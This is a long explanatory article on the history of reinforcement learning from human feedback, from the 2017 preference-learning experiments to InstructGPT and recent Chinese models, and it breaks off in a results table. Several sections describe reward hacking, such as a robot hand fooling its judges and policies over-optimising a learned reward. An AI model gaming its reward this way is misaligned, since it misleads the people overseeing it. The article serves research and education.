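# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from alignment research to Chinese chat models

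## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a machine could learn a goal this way without anyone writing the goal down as a formula. Their motive was largely safety, since most human goals are hard to write down and a powerful system with the wrong goal is dangerous. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. From 2023, Chinese companies including Zhipu, Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek built chat assistants with versions of it.

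Did safety research give Chinese developers the decisive capability behind their assistants, or would copying existing chatbots, ordinary training on example answers and the labs' own engineering have produced much the same result? Answering this requires some background on how such assistants are made.

### The base model and what post-training changes

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. To write, it predicts a likely next piece, adds that to the text so far, and predicts again. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with more questions or a site's menu, because all of these follow questions on the web.

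*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, correctly continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, an executive order on faith-based organisations, an amendment to a treaty on plant varieties, and the remark that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, responds to the same words as a question, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences.

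The difference between the two is post-training, all the training that comes after the text-prediction stage and turns a base model into an assistant. In this case, post-training hardly needed to add knowledge, because the base model produced the right name straight away. But the base model had no tendency to treat the prompt as a request, answer it and stop.

*LIMA* (2023), which Lambert quotes and disagrees with, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in the text-prediction stage, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert accepts that a few thousand example answers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but objects that such gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, according to Lambert, can teach a base model to write out its reasoning and then score higher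 on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert thinks post-training, at least with lighter recipes, draws out ability already latent in the base model. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers redid the post-training, left most of the earlier training alone, and raised its average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48.

A much larger example is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026 on the same base as its predecessor, with about 753 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhipu attributed the whole improvement to post-training. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software jobs, it rose from 46.2 to 66.9. These gains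 are in ability rather than tone, but they are weak evidence for RLHF in particular, because post-training now includes much more than RLHF. Zhipu credited longer training, more varied task environments and more reinforcement learning, and a program can often check whether software works without anyone having to say which version they prefer.

### The three steps

OpenAI set the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

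1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to reproduce example answers to prompts.
2. People then make preference comparisons, each a judgement that one of two outputs is better than the other, and the developer fits a reward model to these judgements so that it can give any output a score.
3. In the reinforcement learning step, the model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes answers to new prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

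*Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer that the model-hosting company Hugging Face published in December 2022, counts the steps differently. It makes text prediction the first step and treats fine-tuning on example answers as a useful extra. The difference has some bearing on how much credit safety research should get. Training on example answers needs no theory of human preference. Reward models, and reinforcement learning against them, are the part that descends from the 2017 work, so any claim for the influence of safety research has to rest mainly on what those two steps add.

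According to Lambert, RLHF adds something to SFT because it judges the answer as a whole. SFT trains the model, one piece of text at a time, towards the wording of a particular example. RLHF trains it on which of two complete answers is better, which also gives it information about what to avoid. RLHF is a more delicate procedure, however, because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy that trains against it too hard can learn to score well without giving people what they want. Hugging Face's explainer gives the example of gibberish that earns a high score.

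Since late 2024, many developers have added a further training stage where the reward comes from a rule or a test, such as checking whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one. Lambert treats this as a separate kind of post-training from preference training. The distinction is useful because recent Chinese models rely a good deal on this newer stage.

### Who was involved

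Three Western organisations did most of the early work. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later became the company behind ChatGPT. DeepMind, in London, belongs to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. By the end of 2022, all three had published on large language models trained with human feedback. Hugging Face's explainer mentions Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and a DeepMind model of 280 billion.

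The Chinese company Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and developed its ChatGLM models with researchers there. Its international brand is Z.ai, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). A team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. Wang Xiaochuan, who founded the search engine Sogou, set up the start-up Baichuan in 2023.

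DeepSeek is unlike its peers. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites an interview in which Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder and chief executive, said he had no interest in developing products and that the goal had always been artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. The newsletter suggests that DeepSeek's closest American counterpart is OpenAI in the years before ChatGPT.

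### From 2017 to December 2026

| Date | Organisation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | A program learns goals from people's choices between clips of behaviour |
| 2019–2020 | OpenAI | The method reaches language models, first on four narrow tasks and then on summarising |
| 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT applies it to a general language model |
| 2022 | Anthropic, DeepMind | Both publish dialogue assistants trained with human feedback |
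| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Zhipu and Tsinghua, Alibaba, Baichuan, DeepSeek | First ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek chat models |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 preview, with open weights |
| 14 August 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3, with new post-training on an old base |
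| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (updated 17 October) |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, with closed weights |
| 23 November 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.4, for subscribers to its coding service |
| Early December 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B, with open weights |

The DeepSeek dates come from the release list on DeepSeek's documentation site (DeepSeek, 2026). "Open weights" means that anyone may download the trained model and run or modify it. Alibaba has recently withheld the weights of one model and released those of another. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters and that the company had released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released a smaller model that people can run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B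 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, is harder to assess. When it appeared in the coding service's menu, the company had not yet published its architecture, size or benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Other developers got access on 2 December; IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) describes it as Zhipu's first flagship on a new design, the Loop Transformer. 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's management expected to launch a successor, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, before the end of December.

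Releases like these seldom isolate the effect of post-training. In announcing V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) mentions larger-scale reinforcement learning, but also a new method for the text-prediction stage, and the model's architecture is new as well. GLM-5.3 is unusual because its base model was left unchanged.

### What "decisive" would mean

Safety-motivated research is work done mainly to keep advanced AI under human control or in line with human aims. This definition covers only the researchers' motives, and other people may use the work for different purposes. ChinaTalk describes early OpenAI as driven by the hope of safe superintelligence, and DeepSeek by ambition for general AI, open-source idealism and national pride, but a reward model works the same way for both. Safety research can also have precursors outside the field. Hugging Face's reading list goes back to TAMER, a 2008 system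 by Knox and Stone in which people scored an agent's actions as it learned, nine years before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. A good argument about the influence of safety research therefore has to establish both that an idea came from that research and that the idea made the difference.

"Decisive" is itself a loose word. It can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

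Whether Chinese assistants needed this research depends largely on how good they had to be. For a while in 2023, it seemed likely that training on example answers was enough. Small teams fine-tuned open base models on modest sets of examples, many of them machine-written, and the resulting models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, behaved surprisingly like ChatGPT. Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. He concludes in his book that later evidence firmly contradicted this view, but his argument is about developers who want the best possible performance, and a merely usable chatbot is a lower bar. Vicuna also learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which had been trained with RLHF, so a lab that skips RLHF but copies such a model's answers still relies on the research indirectly.

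A method can be indispensable and still make little difference to history if someone else would have found it six months later. How long the recipe would have been delayed depends on what we suppose never happened. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT but never published InstructGPT, Chinese labs would have had a product to imitate but no instructions. If nobody had worked on human preferences in 2017, there might have been no such product. A two-year delay would be enormous by the industry's standards. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 places the model three to six months behind the leading systems, though ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt wider, and Zhipu took only two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

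Computing power is the easiest input to count when estimating how much of the assistants' ability came from this research. Lambert compares the 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8 million for the text-prediction stage of V3, the model underneath it, which makes post-training about 5% of the total. The share belonging to human preferences is smaller still, since R1 is best known for checkable rewards. But computing power is a poor measure of importance, because a stage that uses little of it can make the result of a much larger stage usable. Scores before and after a single step on the same base model are better evidence, where labs have published them, though the answer still depends on what the score measures. Lambert insists that serious developers cannot do without preference training, but also says that it mostly concerns style and brings only "a smaller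 bump in capabilities". That bump may hardly affect a mathematics score, yet it could be most of what makes the model an assistant for someone who asked who was president in 2006 and got a paragraph about plant breeders.

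## The 2017 experiments: learning a goal from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A policy acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get more reward. By 2017 researchers had used it to train programs that played Go and Atari video games very well, but games have a built-in reward, such as a win or a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, wanted to train systems on tasks without one.

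"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks whose reward is hard to define. A programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would turn camera images and joint angles into a measure of how well the egg is scrambled. A simple formula that roughly fits the task is risky, because the policy may find a way to increase the reward without doing the job.

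One way around this is for a person to demonstrate the task, so that the system can copy the demonstration or infer a reward from it. But people cannot demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, for example, though most can tell a good backflip from a bad one. A person could instead score everything the policy does, but this was far too slow because policies at the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Other researchers had already trained systems on human ratings and rankings in much simpler settings. The 2017 team reduced the human time required enough to make the approach practical for large neural networks.

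### The training loop

In their method, people judge only a small sample of the policy's behaviour, and a reward model, which Christiano and colleagues called the reward predictor, scores the rest. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the predictor gives it.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
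3. The system refits the reward predictor to the judgements collected so far, and the policy's rewards then come from the updated predictor.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In the robot tasks, a predictor trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither predictor was consistently better.

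Judgements are most useful early on, before the predictor has learned anything. In the Atari experiments, people made the first 500 comparisons on clips of an untrained policy moving at random. Requests for comparisons then became steadily less frequent but continued throughout training, so that the predictor could adapt as the policy's behaviour changed.

### From choices to rewards

The predictor has no correct rewards to learn from, only people's choices. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each added up over all the steps of the clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

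P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This equals 1 / [1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)], so only the difference between the two totals matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the choices people actually made:

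loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person judged the clips equal, both are one half. The system discards pairs the person could not compare.

Suppose the predictor gives every step of one Atari clip 0.04 more reward than the matching step of another. Each clip has 25 steps, so the totals differ by 1, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses that clip, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if they choose the other. A predictor that had learned nothing would give each clip 50% and have a loss of 0.69 either way. Training widens the gap between the totals after an expected choice and narrows it after a surprising one. The surprising choice has more effect because the slope of the loss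 is steeper there, 0.73 compared with 0.27.

The formula alone underestimates how often people make mistakes. When the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single wrong key press would produce a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every clip's chance at or above 5% and limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3. In the worked example, the 73% becomes 71%.

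Researchers still use this preference formula. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses it on pairs of written responses to fit the reward model for a nine-billion-parameter language model trained at Google DeepMind.

### Choosing which clips to show

A single predictor's output doesn't show how reliable it is, so Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They put the three outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. They also used the predictors to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The system drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each predictor estimate which clip a person would prefer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

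Choosing questions this way had mixed results, and in some tasks the policy did better when the system picked pairs at random. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer would improve the predictor, but they left that to future work.

Recent results are still divided. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) prioritized texts on which a grader model's scores varied most between attempts, and found no benefit over random selection. Asghari and colleagues had more success using a group of small networks to estimate how uncertain the reward model was. Their system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. But they also made other changes, including collecting comparisons throughout training, and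 a larger model simulated their raters, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from choosing better comparisons.

### Robots and Atari games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, each with a known reward that they hid from the policy. In the games, they blacked out the score on the screen and removed the signal that a game had ended, since a policy could learn from that signal alone that dying was bad. For comparison, they trained some policies on the true reward and others on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

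The people making the comparisons were mostly contractors, who followed instructions rather than their own tastes. The instructions were to select the clip "in which better things happen", with an explanation of what counted as better. In the shooting game BeamRider, hitting enemy ships was good and getting hit was very bad. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. The experiments therefore tested whether a policy could learn a goal that someone already had in mind from a few hundred or a few thousand choices.

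On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task from the program nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was more useful for training because it also rewarded behaviour that usually led to reward later. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this turned out to help training too.

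The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each.

| Game | How the learned reward compared with the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The program's comparisons matched it or came close, with only 3,300 of them |
| Seaquest, Qbert | The program's comparisons nearly matched it, but more slowly; with human comparisons, the policy never got past Qbert's first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The policy improved a great deal but never matched it |
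| Enduro | Human comparisons did better than the real score |

In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any points to learn from. People gave it credit for getting closer to the other cars. But in Qbert, the short clips were confusing, and people may not have been able to tell which was better. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, says the system failed to work at all in Qbert and Breakout, although the paper reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

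The evidence from real people is thin. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, while the other results average three or five. One researcher supplied the judgements for two of the robot tasks, and progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The evidence that the method was affordable is stronger. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

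The abstract by Christiano and colleagues gives the share of the policy's behaviour that people had to look at as less than 1% in two versions, the one on arXiv and the PDF from NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper. The version on the NeurIPS website gives about 0.1%. The higher figure fits the Atari experiments better, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run.

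### The backflip

The method was meant for goals with no reward to compare against. The best-known demonstration is Hopper's backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time during that period. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, combining the robot's backward rotation with its height and several speeds. The formula produced a flip, but they considered it much less elegant.

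The same method trained a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy trained with about 1,300 comparisons learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted it.

DeepMind's announcement gives the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, but according to the paper, the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for all three new behaviours. The backflip therefore shows that comparisons can teach a goal that has no ready-made reward, while the contractors' work on the standard tasks is better evidence that non-experts can do the teaching.

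### When the learned reward goes wrong

The predictor is reliable only on behaviour similar to what people have judged. To see how much this matters, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly, because the predictor had learned only part of the goal. Leike and colleagues explain that once feedback stops, the policy keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the predictor may reward them too highly. They called exploiting such errors reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

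The same thing happens with language models. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to write short stories, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. When a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B graded the stories, the expert's opinion of them rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best point, this training achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. When the researchers kept retraining the graders on new expert judgements, they achieved around 80% of that improvement, with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training. Updating the graders during training does not explain the whole difference, because the fixed grader had never learned from the expert.

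Fresh feedback does not help when the people giving it are mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The people watching thought it was grasping the object and rewarded it, so the predictor learned their preferences correctly even though their judgment was wrong. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth, but finding an equivalent is much harder for a long answer on a subject the reader does not know.

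### Why safety researchers did this work

Both laboratories presented the work as safety research in their announcements, and OpenAI said it had developed the algorithm with DeepMind's safety team. But the paper first argues that a way to train on goals that are hard to specify would make reinforcement learning more widely applicable, and then connects the problem to the concern that AI systems may pursue objectives that differ from human values.

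Amodei saw no conflict between the two aims. In July 2017 he discussed the work with the blogger jefftk (2017), who summarised the talk in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Amodei worried that machine learning was improving faster at predicting and acting than at taking on complex goals, and that people might have too little practice at setting such goals by the time very capable systems arrived. He thought safety research should also be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, partly because practical results would show whether it was on the right track. When jefftk asked whether industry would do such work anyway, Amodei replied that companies would tend to invest too little in it because much of the benefit was long-term. Later that year, Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017) quoted his advice to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems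 today".

Christiano's reasons went back to 2015. He thought the simplest workable way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rated highly. Writing down human values as a formula seemed to him much less promising. He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm that nobody could stop in time.

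He hoped that more elaborate methods would deal with these problems, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But these methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical even in its basic form. So he wanted to get the basic form working first. He considered using a program in place of human judges, until Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm.

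The idea of training a question-answering system this way predates the robot experiments. Christiano's earlier essay on keeping AI under control, *Efficient feedback* (reproduced on Arbital), uses such a system as its main example. It argues that training on a fixed set of human answers treats every other answer as worthless and forces the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better in its own way. The essay proposes training an evaluator alongside the system to predict people's ratings. It suggests that comparisons may work better than scores for this, because a scoring scale would need constant adjustment as the answers improved. The essay outlines most of what OpenAI later did with InstructGPT, apart from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

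The method was also easy for others to use. In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version with a web page for collecting comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the whole system took fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents it trained. Applying the method to language took longer. Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford tried it on a text model in mid-2017, but the model was of an older type and the results were not promising enough to scale up. OpenAI did not complete its first project using the method on language models until 2019.

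## InstructGPT and the three-step recipe

Christiano had hoped to train a language model on human preferences by mid-2018. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he calls this timetable too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the time of the failed 2017 prototype, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study the method. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own software for working with large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

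### Happy endings and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported the team's first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each judgement, a person read four outputs and picked the best.

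On the style tasks, people preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 judgements to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 judgements gave no better results. The trained model also won 77% of comparisons with a model that had learned from an automatic happiness classifier built on Amazon reviews.

If a model is rewarded only for sounding happy, its text does not need to make sense. In one test without any restraint, the model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, an idea they took from earlier work on dialogue. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the original model's. It keeps the text readable and close to the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model is most reliable.

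A programming mistake showed how much the penalty mattered. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the model anchored to natural language, so the policy learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

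The summarisation model, trained on 60,000 judgements, mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the ones people had written 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred a summary made up of the source's first three sentences to the model's.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model had 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labellers rejected the human summaries so often. The researchers suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied sentences,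 which is quick. The researchers agreed with each other on the best output about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40%.

So the reward model had learned to favour the wrong thing because the labellers had rewarded it, much as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed their practice of feeding judgements into training continuously. By the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. They planned to collect judgements in large batches in future and check each batch before training on it.

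### Better summaries and over-optimisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that plan with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them only on Reddit posts. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. Labellers now chose between two summaries. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

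The 2020 project also started every policy from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ziegler and colleagues had tried SFT, but their main models went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. With SFT, the 2020 project had all three steps of the later recipe.

Labellers compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained with SFT alone. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored around 70%, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered its score to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over an SFT model of the same size. The model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of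 equal size that had been trained on news, which is some evidence that it had learned more than how to summarise Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise a policy against a fixed reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the labelling was much more careful than before.

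They also found that the reward model undervalued shorter summaries. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people chose the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training a policy on these scores can therefore make its summaries longer.

The 2020 results are good evidence that comparisons improve on example answers alone, but weaker evidence that collecting them is the better use of money. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics chip running for 320 days). The SFT models learned from existing summaries by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test how well an SFT model would have done if the labellers had spent the same hours writing excellent summaries.

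### From research project to product

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In his account, the team refined the method in the 2020 paper until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him. The people who turned the method into a product therefore came largely from the group that had developed it as safety research.

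OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that customers prompted over the internet. Because GPT-3 only continued text, customers seldom sent it plain instructions, so OpenAI had few to train on. It paid contractors to write some, along with example answers, and in early 2021 it released a trial model trained on these with SFT alone. Customers could try this model on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. Most of the prompts for the later steps came from the Playground.

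### The data for each step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the full recipe and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement after passing a test of how well they recognised and handled sensitive material.

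| Step | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All from customers | Nothing |

The SFT figure overstates the size of the set because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training prompts by selecting different examples each time. Around 96% of all the data was in English. Chat made up only about 8% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, while 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

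Ranking several answers at once saves effort because the contractor reads the prompt only once. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers discarded ties.

These comparisons overlap heavily, since each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and began to memorise them. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step. Otherwise they used the same comparison loss as in 2017, averaged over the pairs from each prompt.

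The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored answers from the 175-billion-parameter policy. A larger one might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more computation. In a test with the contractors split into groups, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on and 70% of the choices of others. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the 6-billion-parameter models matched a contractor's choices nearly as often as another contractor did.

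### The training objective

For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO. The policy wrote 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt. The policy began as an SFT model, and training increased the following quantity:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)]

- x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
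- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives the same answer.
- β is the weight of the KL penalty, which OpenAI set at 0.02.
- z is a passage from the text that GPT-3 originally learned to predict, and π(z) is the probability that the policy gives to it.
- γ is the weight of this pretraining term, which OpenAI set at 27.8.
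- E means an average, first over prompts and the policy's answers, then over passages of the original text.

The first part of the objective balances the score against the KL penalty. Suppose one answer scores 1 point higher than another, which means the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The penalty cancels that advantage only if the logarithm reaches 50, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. In an answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), this happens when the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as likely as the SFT model did. The policy can therefore change its wording considerably to get a better score, but the penalty grows as it moves further from the SFT model.

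The last term is ordinary text prediction. While the policy learns to earn higher scores from the reward model, it also continues training on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight passages for every answer it writes. OpenAI added this term because the first models trained without it lost some of GPT-3's abilities.

### What people preferred

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 ranked lowest. A carefully chosen prompt with worked examples improved it, SFT improved it further, and full RLHF ranked highest. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

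| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% |

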